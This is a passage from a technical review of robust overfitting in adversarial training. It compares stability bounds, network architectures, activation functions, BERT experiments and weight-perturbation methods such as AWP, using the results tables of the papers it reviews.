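With σ² = 0.04 and R = 0.01, the guaranteed gap shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 0.03 without an attack to 0.0175 when Lρ is 0.05 and zero when Lρ reaches 0.1. The real gap may be larger. The guaranteed gap comes from fitting label noise, which ordinary training can also do, so it can't explain why adversarial training overfits more.

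The bounds are also of little use at the scale of CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is only about 1.004. More and colleagues derive another bound for predictors with low robust loss. This bound depends on ρ, but is informative only if the training loss is below the noise level by more than a constant times n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is about 0.996, and a million times as many images would lower it only to 0.992.

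Like the results on sample size, the work by More and colleagues concerns a persistent gap. It treats the predictor as a single function, so it can't show which layer makes the output change too quickly, and it includes no experiments.

### Memorising attacks without losing ordinary accuracy

A separate question is why robust networks still classify unaltered test images well. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) shows that a network can classify these images well while resisting attacks only on its training images. The result assumes that the two classes lie more than twice the perturbation budget apart, and that a moderately sized network can classify unaltered images accurately but cannot classify robustly.

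They then construct a classifier that gives any input within the perturbation budget of a training image that image's label, and uses the ordinary classifier everywhere else. It resists every attack on the training images but is as vulnerable as the ordinary classifier on new ones. Memorising N training images of dimension D this way takes roughly N × D extra parameters, whereas a classifier that is also robust on new images can need a number exponential in D.

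The construction doesn't realistically describe a trained network, though. N × D is about 154 million for CIFAR-10, yet Ramkumar and colleagues' PreActResNet-18 reached 92% robust training accuracy with far fewer weights. It also kept about 44% robust accuracy on test images, so some of its robustness generalized.

Li and Li also follow the training of a two-layer convolutional network. Each artificial image has one patch with a signal that gives away its class, and the other patches contain only noise. The attacker can change only the signal, but the budget is almost as large as the signal itself. Training has three phases:

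1. The network starts to learn the signal.
2. The signal has almost disappeared from the attacked images, so the network nearly stops learning it.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image until it also classifies the attacked versions correctly.

In the end, the network has learned enough of the signal to classify unaltered images, but the noise it has memorised doesn't help it with new images. Its robust test error is at least about one half.

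In a simulation with 20 training examples, robust accuracy was 100% on the training data and 17.5% on the test data, while ordinary test accuracy was 98.5%. This only weakly supports the theorem, because Li and Li set both the attacker's budget and the signal strength to 10, and the theorem requires the budget to be smaller. With the two equal, the attacker could erase the signal completely, so no classifier could have been reliably robust on new images.

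The order of the phases resembles robust overfitting, since memorisation comes last. But the theorem bounds robust test error only at the end of training and doesn't show that it was ever lower. It therefore explains how robust test error can end up above robust training error, but not why it would rise during training. Li and Li fix the second layer's weights, so only the first layer learns. Their result shows that a network doesn't need to be deep to memorise attacked images, but not whether a deep network would memorise them in its early or later layers.

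Memorisation doesn't always lead to poor robustness either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a small robust test error if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation. Li and Li's gap may depend heavily on a perturbation budget that almost cancels the signal.

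### A bound that grows during training

Algorithmic stability comes closer to explaining the fall, because it takes the length of training into account. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting network's loss on any input. A stable method therefore has a small generalisation gap on average.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, imagine two training runs that start from the same weights and differ in one of n examples. They assume that the loss is convex in the weights, that changing the weights changes it at a rate of at most L, and that its gradient changes smoothly with both the weights and the input. If the learning rate α is small enough, the two runs can drift apart in two ways:

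- About once in every n steps, the runs use different examples, which can move them apart by up to 2Lα.
- When they use the same example, ordinary training doesn't increase the distance between them. In adversarial training, the distance can grow by up to ηα because of the gradient jumps that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues described. Here η = 2L_z ε, where L_z limits how fast the gradient changes with the input.

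Adding up these distances over T steps and multiplying by L gives

$$\text{robust generalisation gap}\ \le\ L\left(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

The second term in the brackets, 2L/n, shrinks as the training set grows, but the adversarial term, η, does not. With L = 1, η = 0.001 and 50,000 images, 2L/n is 0.00004, so η is 25 times as large. Doubling the number of images would reduce the bound by only about 2%.

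For a fixed learning rate, Xiao and colleagues add a bound on how far training is from minimising the loss, which shrinks roughly as 1/(αT). The total first falls and then rises, with its minimum at

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}}$$

where D is the distance between the initial and the best weights. A larger budget brings the minimum forward. Of the theories here, this is the only one that predicts both an improvement and a later decline, which is what robust overfitting looks like.

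Xiao and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 with perturbation budgets (ε) from 2/255 to 10/255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets, consistent with the bound. But Wang and colleagues found that overfitting was worst at around 10/255 and milder at larger budgets, whereas the bound keeps rising with ε.

The bound also doesn't explain the timing of robust overfitting under the usual schedule. It depends on the sum of the learning rates over training. If each epoch adds its learning rate to the sum, the first 100 epochs at 0.1 add 10, the next 50 at 0.01 add 0.5 and the last 50 at 0.001 add 0.05. About 95% of the bound's growth therefore comes before the first drop in the learning rate, whereas robust overfitting usually comes after it. In Wang and colleagues' run at a constant rate of 0.1, the sum reached 100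 without any overfitting. These results don't contradict the bound, which only limits how large the gap can be, but they show that it doesn't account for whatever a low learning rate changes.

It also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Xiao and colleagues prove a similar bound without convexity, but it requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/t. Their lower bound shows that the adversarial term remains for at least some loss functions that meet their conditions. However, that bound is on the distance between the weights of the two runs, so it doesn't guarantee any loss of test accuracy.

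*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that this kind of stability doesn't account for the data distribution. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that an extra term also appears in bounds for other training methods whose loss isn't smooth, so such a term isn't unique to adversarial training. The constants L and L_z cover all the weights together, so the theory makes no prediction about individual layers.

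### Attacked images become harder to learn from

Adversarial training also differs from ordinary training in that its data change as the network learns. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) tested whether these changes make the data harder to generalise from. They saved checkpoints during PGD training and used each one to perturb the training and test images. For each checkpoint, they trained a network from scratch on the fixed set of perturbed training images, using ordinary training, and tested it on the test images perturbed by the same checkpoint.

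The new networks' test error rose sharply around the time robust overfitting began. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Dataset | Earlier checkpoint | Test error (%) | Later checkpoint | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 3.6 | 120 | 23.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 19 | 120 | 48.99 |
| Ten-class version of ImageNet | 20 | 21.65 | 60 | 38.52 |

On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the new networks' error stayed low throughout. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay (an ℓ2 penalty on the weights) reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the new networks' error, while weaker decay increased both.

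The attack needs the correct label, even for test images, so the perturbations can reveal the class. The 3.6% error at checkpoint 80 is slightly below the roughly 4% that Tian and Mao report for ordinary training on unaltered images, which suggests that the new networks used such clues. The later rise in error could therefore mean that the clues became less consistent, rather than that the images became harder to recognise.

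Tian and Mao's own explanation is compatible with this. They started the attack from pairs of random points near the same image and measured the average squared distance between the results, which they call local dispersion. Local dispersion grew during training, even though the perturbed images moved closer to the originals on average. They suggest that the decision boundary becomes more irregular as the network fits the attacked training images. Attacks on a linear classifier all push in the same direction, but near an irregular boundary, attacks from similar starting points can go in different directions.

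They also prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap on the perturbed data, and this bound grows with dispersion. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate with the input, and that each real image is a randomly perturbed version of one that can be classified robustly. But PGD keeps every colour value within ε of the original, so dispersion can raise the bound by a factor of at most about 2.4. The measured error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold, so the bound can't explain the size of the increase.

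Unlike the results on sample size, these experiments track changes during training, so they are relevant to robust overfitting itself, but they don't establish its cause. Harder data could make the network overfit, an overfitted network could produce more scattered perturbations, or a lower learning rate could cause both. Tian and Mao also measure overfitting by the robust generalisation gap, not by the fall in test accuracy.

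The experiments don't separate the effects of different layers, because PGD uses gradients from the whole network. Maini and colleagues' replacement test could separate them if it were applied to a late checkpoint before perturbing the images. If restoring a later stage lowered the new networks' error but restoring an early one did not, this would link the scattered perturbations to changes in the later layers.

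## Does the architecture change how much a network overfits?

Theories of robust generalisation mostly treat a network as a single function, so they predict little about how its design affects overfitting. Experiments can compare designs directly, but they need to separate robust accuracy at the best checkpoint from the gap between the best and last checkpoints. For example, a network that peaks at 55% robust accuracy and ends at 50% has a larger gap than one that peaks at 45% and ends at 44%, yet it is more robust at both points.

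### Wider networks

Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets with different width factors on CIFAR-10. Wider networks had lower robust test error at their best checkpoint, so extra width helps if training stops early. But at every width, robust test error was significantly higher at the end of training than at the best checkpoint.

At the end of training, robust test error followed double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as a network grows, rises around the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again at larger sizes. Double descent is a common explanation for why very large networks don't overfit in ordinary training.

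Rice and colleagues found that extra width lowered robust test error while extra training raised it, although both can count as making a model more complex. They therefore treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate, but much longer runs by Chengyu Dong and colleagues later cast doubt on that distinction.

More capacity may also help little without more data. Prach and Lampert argue that capacity doesn't currently limit robustness on CIFAR-10, because their networks already fit the training images robustly. They expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

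### Less capacity in the last stage

How capacity is distributed across the network also matters. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks, all with width factor 10. They tried all 125 combinations of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 8/255 and tested it against 20-step attacks.

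The five most robust networks each had only one or three blocks in the last stage, while the standard design ranked 45th. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the last stage also raised robustness, but only down to a width factor of about 4. The table shows some of the designs, with the stages in order from input to output.

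| Blocks per stage | Width factors | Weights (millions) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 (standard) | 10, 10, 10 | 46 | about 52 |
| 9, 7, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 22.2 | about 54 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 11 | about 50 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 | 50.9 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 | 54.1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 | 55.0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 | 55.4 |

A network with less than a tenth as many weights as the standard design was about two percentage points more robust. But these scores probably come from the best checkpoints, because the largest network's score of 55.35% is also its best score in a later comparison. If so, they show how to raise peak robustness during training but not how to prevent the decline that follows.

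The later comparison reports scores for both checkpoints. It compares the 20-20-8 network with WideResNet-34-12, which has almost the same number of weights. It also tests VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 with less capacity in their later parts. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. All scores are under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255.

| Dataset, network and training | Usual design, best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) | Reduced last stage, best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) |
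|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, PGD | 49.18 | 46.06 | 3.12 | 50.03 | 46.75 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, TRADES | 51.83 | 48.48 | 3.35 | 53.46 | 50.90 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, MART | 51.21 | 47.68 | 3.53 | 52.48 | 49.90 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11, PGD | 39.84 | 37.21 | 2.63 | 40.65 | 38.44 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121, PGD | 50.34 | 47.16 | 3.18 | 50.54 | 47.75 | 2.79 |
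| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, PGD | 24.42 | 22.27 | 2.15 | 25.20 | 22.72 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, TRADES | 24.85 | 24.58 | 0.27 | 25.23 | 25.13 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, MART | 26.92 | 23.33 | 3.59 | 28.63 | 25.60 | 3.03 |

The new designs had a higher best score in every row, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The gap shrank by up to one point in six rows and grew slightly in the other two, both of which use a WideResNet with plain PGD training. Huang and colleagues also tested a network designed by an automatic search, but some of its scores are identical to those of DenseNet-121, probably by mistake, so it is not in the table.

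### Does this support the later-layer account?

The WideResNet comparison is a fairly direct test of whether the later layers overfit because they have too much capacity, and it supports that idea only weakly, although these results seem to fit it at first. Based on the channel counts, the last stage holds about 50.7 million weights in WideResNet-34-12 (76% of the total) and 24.5 million in the 20-20-8 network (36%). If the size of the last stage determined how much a network overfits, halving it should have clearly reduced the gap under plain PGD training, but the gap grew by 0.16 points on CIFAR-10.

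This doesn't rule out the later-layer explanation. A last stage with 24.5 million weights is still more than twice the size of a whole PreActResNet-18, which overfits badly, so the cut may have been too small. The first two stages also became much wider, which could have increased overfitting. For now, the results are better evidence that the usual design wastes capacity in its last stage than that this capacity causes robust overfitting. A cleaner test would compare the 10-10-10 and 10-10-4 networks, which differ only in the last stage, at both checkpoints and include their robust training accuracy.

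Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve overfitting, in which extra capacity makes a network less robust by raising its Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network with n layers of width h_j and independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ_j, they prove that the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

and they derive a similar bound for convolutional networks. Fewer or narrower layers give a lower bound if the weights keep the same spread. Common ways of initialising a network use smaller weights in wider layers, however, which cancels much of the effect of width.

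Narrowing the first stage also lowers the bound, so the bound can't explain why only shrinking the last stage helps. Huang and colleagues' measurements of trained networks partly explain this. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive to attacks, but not the network as a whole. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but didn't improve its robust accuracy. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't determine robustness, probably because the first two stages need enough capacity to learn from the attacked images.

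### Activation functions with low curvature

A network applies an activation function to the output of each neuron. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) compared ReLU with four smooth functions in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They measured a function's curvature by the largest value of its second derivative, which shows how sharply its slope can change. For example, SiLU, which multiplies its input x by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has a curvature of 0.5, reached when x is zero. ReLU has a corner at zero, so its curvature there is undefined.

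The ResNet-18 networks were trained for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 8/255, and the best checkpoint was chosen with a validation set. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20 with five restarts. The curvatures were calculated from the functions' formulas.

| Activation | Curvature | CIFAR-10, training images at the end (%) | CIFAR-10, best (%) | CIFAR-10, last (%) | Gap (points) | CIFAR-100, best (%) | CIFAR-100, last (%) | Gap (points) |
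|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.27 | 50.31 | 47.21 | 3.10 | 22.48 | 18.62 | 3.86 |
| ReLU | undefined | 82.46 | 51.06 | 49.25 | 1.81 | 25.91 | 18.81 | 7.10 |
| GeLU | 0.8 | 65.45 | 50.15 | 49.31 | 0.84 | 26.33 | 21.56 | 4.77 |
| Mish | 0.6 | 57.00 | 49.62 | 49.18 | 0.44 | 25.88 | 24.27 | 1.61 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15 | 49.41 | 48.91 | 0.50 | 25.82 | 24.29 | 1.53 |

On CIFAR-10, SiLU lost much less robustness than ReLU between its best and final checkpoints, but it was less robust at both. On CIFAR-100, the two activations had almost equally robust best checkpoints, but SiLU ended training 5.5 points more robust, so there it would help only someone who trains to the end.

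Singla and colleagues motivate the link between curvature and robustness with a two-layer network. In such a network, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the input are proportional to those of the activation function. They combine this with an earlier result on the smallest ℓ2 change δ* that alters a network's answer:

$$\lVert\delta^*\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)$$

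Here c is how far the output is from the decision threshold, g is the gradient of the output and ν is the output's largest curvature in any direction. If c and the length of g are both 1, lowering ν from 2 to 0.5 raises the bound from 0.62 to 0.83, so an attacker would need a larger change. But changing the activation function also changes c and g during training. The argument predicts greater robustness rather than a smaller gap, but on CIFAR-10 the low-curvature functions were slightly less robust than ReLU at their best checkpoints.

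A simpler explanation is that low curvature makes it harder for the network to fit the training images, as Rice and colleagues' strong weight penalties do. With SiLU, robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at 56%, compared with 82% for ReLU.

The robust generalisation gap can be a misleading measure of robust overfitting, as Singla and colleagues' experiments with PSwish show. PSwish is a version of SiLU with adjustable curvature. It multiplies x by the sigmoid of βx, so its curvature is β/2. When they raised β from 0.5 to 10, the robust generalisation gap grew from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but robust test accuracy at the end of training also rose, from 45.2% to 50.6%. With β = 10, the best checkpoint was 0.33 points more robust than ReLU's, which puts its robust test accuracy at about 51.4%. The network therefore lost only about 0.8 points after its peak, despite a curvature of 5 and 89%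 robust accuracy on the training images. This means that a network can have a small best-to-last gap without low curvature, and that fitting the training images closely doesn't always cause a large gap.

An activation function doesn't have to be smooth to reduce the generalisation gap. LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by a constant k instead of setting them to zero, so its corner at zero becomes less sharp as k approaches 1. Raising k from −0.2 to 0.5 cut the gap from 37.7 to 4.0 points, while robust test accuracy at the end of training stayed between 48.2% and 49.6%.

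The activation function can also change the effect of width. When Singla and colleagues repeated the width experiment, ReLU networks showed double descent, but wider SiLU networks consistently had lower final robust error. A SiLU network with width factor 4 did about as well as a ReLU network with width factor 15. In very wide networks, ReLU and SiLU ended training with about the same error.

### Normalisation

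Batch normalisation rescales each channel by its mean and variance. During training, it calculates these from the current batch of images, and afterwards it uses averages stored during training. According to *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020), attacks shift the inputs to these layers so that the stored averages no longer match them. Calculating the mean and variance from the test batch instead removed the extra vulnerability from batch normalisation, but this requires a large batch at test time.

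A related problem arises when training mixes unaltered and attacked images, because one set of averages has to fit both. On ImageNet, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports much stronger robustness when the two kinds of image are normalised separately. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) instead proposes training on the mixture without normalisation layers.

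These results concern robust accuracy and don't show that normalisation affects the best-to-last gap. The problem with mixing clean and attacked images also doesn't arise in the same way in standard PGD training, which uses only attacked images.

A network can have a large robust generalisation gap without batch normalisation. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks don't use it, yet they were far more robust on training images than on test images. One of their architectures reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the loss function, so the restrictions that make a network 1-Lipschitz don't prevent it from generalising well in ordinary classification. An experimenter could test whether normalisation contributes to the later decline by training the same network with and without it and comparing both checkpoints.

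### Vision transformers

Vision transformers can underfit the training images instead. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, trained a large transformer, ViT-B, on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD attacks and ε = 8/255. Starting from random weights, it reached only about 30% robust accuracy on the training images. Ordinary pre-training on ImageNet fixed this and raised robust test accuracy by about 20 points.

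Mo and colleagues then doubled the length of training from 40 to 80 epochs. Neither ViT-B nor Swin-B, another transformer, became more robust, and longer training may have made them slightly less so. This is only weak evidence of robust overfitting, because the learning rate first dropped at epoch 36 of the short run and epoch 75 of the long one, leaving only four or five epochs at a lower rate. Rice and colleagues' networks trained for 100 epochs after the first drop. Mo and colleagues' schedule works much like early stopping, so a small decline in their runs doesn't show that transformers resist robust overfitting.

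Their comparison with convolutional networks is of robust accuracy, and the result depends on the dataset. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 scored 49.0% and Swin-Ti, a transformer of similar size, scored 44.0%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, the ResNet-50 scored 61.0% and Swin-Ti 71.8%. Pre-training on ImageNet may explain part of Swin-Ti's advantage on Imagenette.

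Other work on transformers treats robust overfitting as a known risk. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) guards against it by keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under FGSM. Gopal and colleagues' SAFER trains only the sharpest layers, also to prevent it. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, argues that choosing layers this way may miss layers whose gradients are only temporarily small.

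For the two-layer transformer in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, robust test error at the end of training is at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\right)^2\right)$$

where μ is the signal that identifies the class, τ is the perturbation budget for each patch, d is the dimension of a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. If C·d·SNR² is 20, a budget half the length of the signal gives a bound of 0.7%, but a budget of 80% gives 45%.

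Attention, which combines information from different patches in a transformer, is most useful in this model when the perturbation budget is small. At moderate budgets, the perturbations cancel most of what attention would otherwise learn, so it gives nearly equal weight to every patch and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The theorem covers only the end of training, so it can't show whether robustness was higher at an earlier checkpoint.

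### Adding attention to other networks

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that attention makes networks more robust but also causes robust overfitting. State space models read an image as a sequence of pixels and update an internal state at each step. Qi and colleagues trained five of these models on CIFAR-10 for 180 epochs, using ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 0.031. Only one of the five, Mega, includes attention.

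| Model | PGD-10, best (%) | PGD-10, last (%) | Gap (points) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.19 | 35.66 | 0.53 | 30.90 | 30.60 | 0.30 |
| DSS | 37.31 | 37.07 | 0.24 | 31.65 | 31.60 | 0.05 |
| S5 | 31.49 | 31.13 | 0.36 | 28.89 | 28.69 | 0.20 |
| Mamba | 35.98 | 35.07 | 0.91 | 33.07 | 32.28 | 0.79 |
| Mega | 40.53 | 30.68 | 9.85 | 25.79 | 25.26 | 0.53 |

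Mega lost almost ten points under PGD-10 but only half a point under AutoAttack, so its robust overfitting was less severe than the PGD-10 result suggests. Its best checkpoint scored 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, which means much of its apparent robustness came from resisting the weaker attack. Most of its later loss was in this resistance rather than in robustness to stronger attacks. Mega was also the least robust of the five under AutoAttack.

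With TRADES, Mega was the most robust of the five models under AutoAttack, at 37.5%, and again lost only about half a point by the end of training. Attention may help robustness with a suitable training method, but these results don't show that it causes robust overfitting. Mega also updates its state differently from the other models, so attention isn't the only possible explanation for its results.

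### Pretrained language models

Language models show a similar pattern, at least in their loss. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT on SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative. They used three adversarial training methods, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, which alter each word's numerical vector rather than the word itself. With all three, the loss on attacked training sentences fell to nearly zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test sentences kept rising.

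Robust overfitting began earlier in BERT than in image classifiers, which usually become more robust on new images before they decline. BERT's robust test loss rose from the start of training, perhaps because pre-training had already taught the model enough to fit the small task quickly. Zhu and Rao identify robust overfitting by this rise in loss. As in Cianfarani and colleagues' experiments, a rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean a fall in robust accuracy.

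Zhu and Rao attribute robust overfitting to the models memorising attacks seen in training. When they attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points, models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still had a small loss, so the models had learned to resist more than one particular perturbation of each sentence. But their accuracy on attacked training sentences dropped sharply when the attack used more than the ten steps used in training. Zhu and Rao treat the extra steps as a larger perturbation.

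Common regularisation methods worked no better than in image classifiers. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, stopped the robust test loss from rising only at rates of 70% or more, and robust accuracy was then low. Weight decay didn't stop the rise, and strong weight decay lowered robust accuracy. Zhu and Rao had more success with flooding, which replaces the training loss J₀ with

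$$J=|J_0-b|+b$$

where b is a chosen minimum, such as 0.1. If the loss falls to 0.04, J is 0.16, and the next update raises J₀ back towards 0.1. Like MLCAT in image classifiers, flooding prevents the model from fitting its training data too closely. Zhu and Rao report that it reduced robust overfitting and improved robustness with all three methods. Without adversarial training, it gave no consistent benefit, since accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, was 7.0% without flooding and between 4.1% and 7.5% with it.

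## Which training methods reduce robust overfitting?

Some training methods reduce robust overfitting by perturbing or averaging the weights, softening the labels or adding training images, without changing the network's design or targeting particular layers. On CIFAR-10, the most effective ones almost close the gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints, but their best checkpoints are only two to four points more robust than the best checkpoint from plain PGD training. A common explanation is that these methods lead the network to a flat minimum of the loss.

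### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The best weights for new images differ from the best weights for the training images. Suppose a network has a single weight, and training finds a value 0.1 away from the best value for new images. If the minimum is sharp and the loss rises by 100 times the squared distance from it, the loss on new images is 1.0 higher than it could be. If the minimum is flatter and the loss rises by only the squared distance, the loss on new images is 0.01 higher.

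Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, connected robust overfitting to the sharpness of the loss surface. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, moved its weights in random directions and measured how the loss changed. The loss surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the robust generalisation gap grew. Earlier studies had not found this connection, probably because they attacked the original network once and reused those perturbations after moving the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang ran a new attack each time they moved the weights.

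They also give a theoretical reason to expect the connection. For a random shift u of the weights, a PAC-Bayes bound limits the expected robust error on new images:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\text{test error}(w+u)]\ \le\ \rho(w)+\big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\big\}+4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\Big(\mathrm{KL}+\ln\tfrac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

Here ρ is robust training error, n is the number of images, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The term in curly brackets measures sharpness. (The paper doesn't divide the logarithm by n, which looks like a misplaced bracket.) KL measures how far the shifted weights are from a random starting guess. If the shift is typically as long as the weights, KL is half the number of weights, or about 5.6 million in a PreActResNet-18. The last term is then about 42 for CIFAR-10. Because an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing for a network of this size,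 though it does motivate the search for flat minima.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

AWP trains a network to keep its loss low even after the most harmful small shift v of its weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{in every layer } l$$

The limit on v is proportional to the size of each layer's weights. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 can shift by at most 0.1. A fixed limit would affect equivalent networks differently, because with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

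For each batch of images, the training program takes four steps:

1. It attacks the images with ten-step PGD, using the current weights.
2. It computes how the batch's average loss depends on the weights, then shifts every layer in the direction that raises this loss, up to the limit.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. It removes the shift and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

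One gradient step is enough to find the shift, so AWP adds only about 8% to the training time. The table compares the robust test accuracy of AWP and plain PGD training under PGD-20 in a PreActResNet-18. The best CIFAR-10 scores under the ℓ∞ budget come from a separate comparison in the same paper.

| Dataset and budget | PGD training, best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) | AWP, best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) |
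|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36 | 44.49 | 8.87 | 59.12 | 55.87 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79 | 44.44 | 8.35 | 55.39 | 54.73 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22 | 20.82 | 6.40 | 30.71 | 30.28 | 0.43 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87 | 65.03 | 1.84 | 72.57 | 67.73 | 4.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15 | 65.93 | 3.22 | 72.69 | 72.08 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33 | 35.27 | 6.06 | 45.60 | 44.66 | 0.94 |

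AWP raised both scores in every row and nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But on SVHN under the ℓ2 budget, the gap grew because the best score rose by 5.7 points and the final score by only 2.7.

AWP allows every layer's weights the same relative shift during training, but Wu, Xia and Wang found that it made the deeper layers' trained weights smaller and left the distribution of the early layers' weights much the same. This fits the idea that later layers overfit more, although the size of a layer's weights is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

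### Does flatness prevent overfitting?

AWP changes more than flatness, so its success doesn't show that flatness is the cause. Stutz and colleagues tested the connection across many training methods, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They measured how much the loss under attack rises when the weights shift:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w+\nu,x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w,x+\delta,y),\qquad \|\nu_l\|_2\le\xi\,\|w_l\|_2$$

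This average-case score uses ten random shifts of up to half the length of each layer's weights (ξ = 0.5). A worst-case score uses the most harmful shift found, with ξ = 0.00075. Lower scores mean a flatter minimum. Like AWP's limit, these scores don't depend on the scale of the weights. The largest curvature of the loss, a common alternative, depends on scale. Rescaling the same network changed this curvature from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting the network's robustness.

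Across all the networks, robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness. This casts some doubt on the rationale for AWP, which seeks flatness in the worst-case direction. The table gives some of the results, with robust error measured by AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. The early-stopped column gives the error at the checkpoint that early stopping selected.

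| Training | Final test error (%) | Early-stopped test error (%) | Final training error (%) | Average-case score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 62.8 | 54.6 | 10.7 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 48.9 | 43.2 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 53.6 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5 | 56.5 | 39.0 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
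| Strong weight decay | 58.1 | 54.8 | 32.8 | 0.50 | 3.93 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 56.9 | 46.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation | 60.0 | 53.7 | 5.6 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
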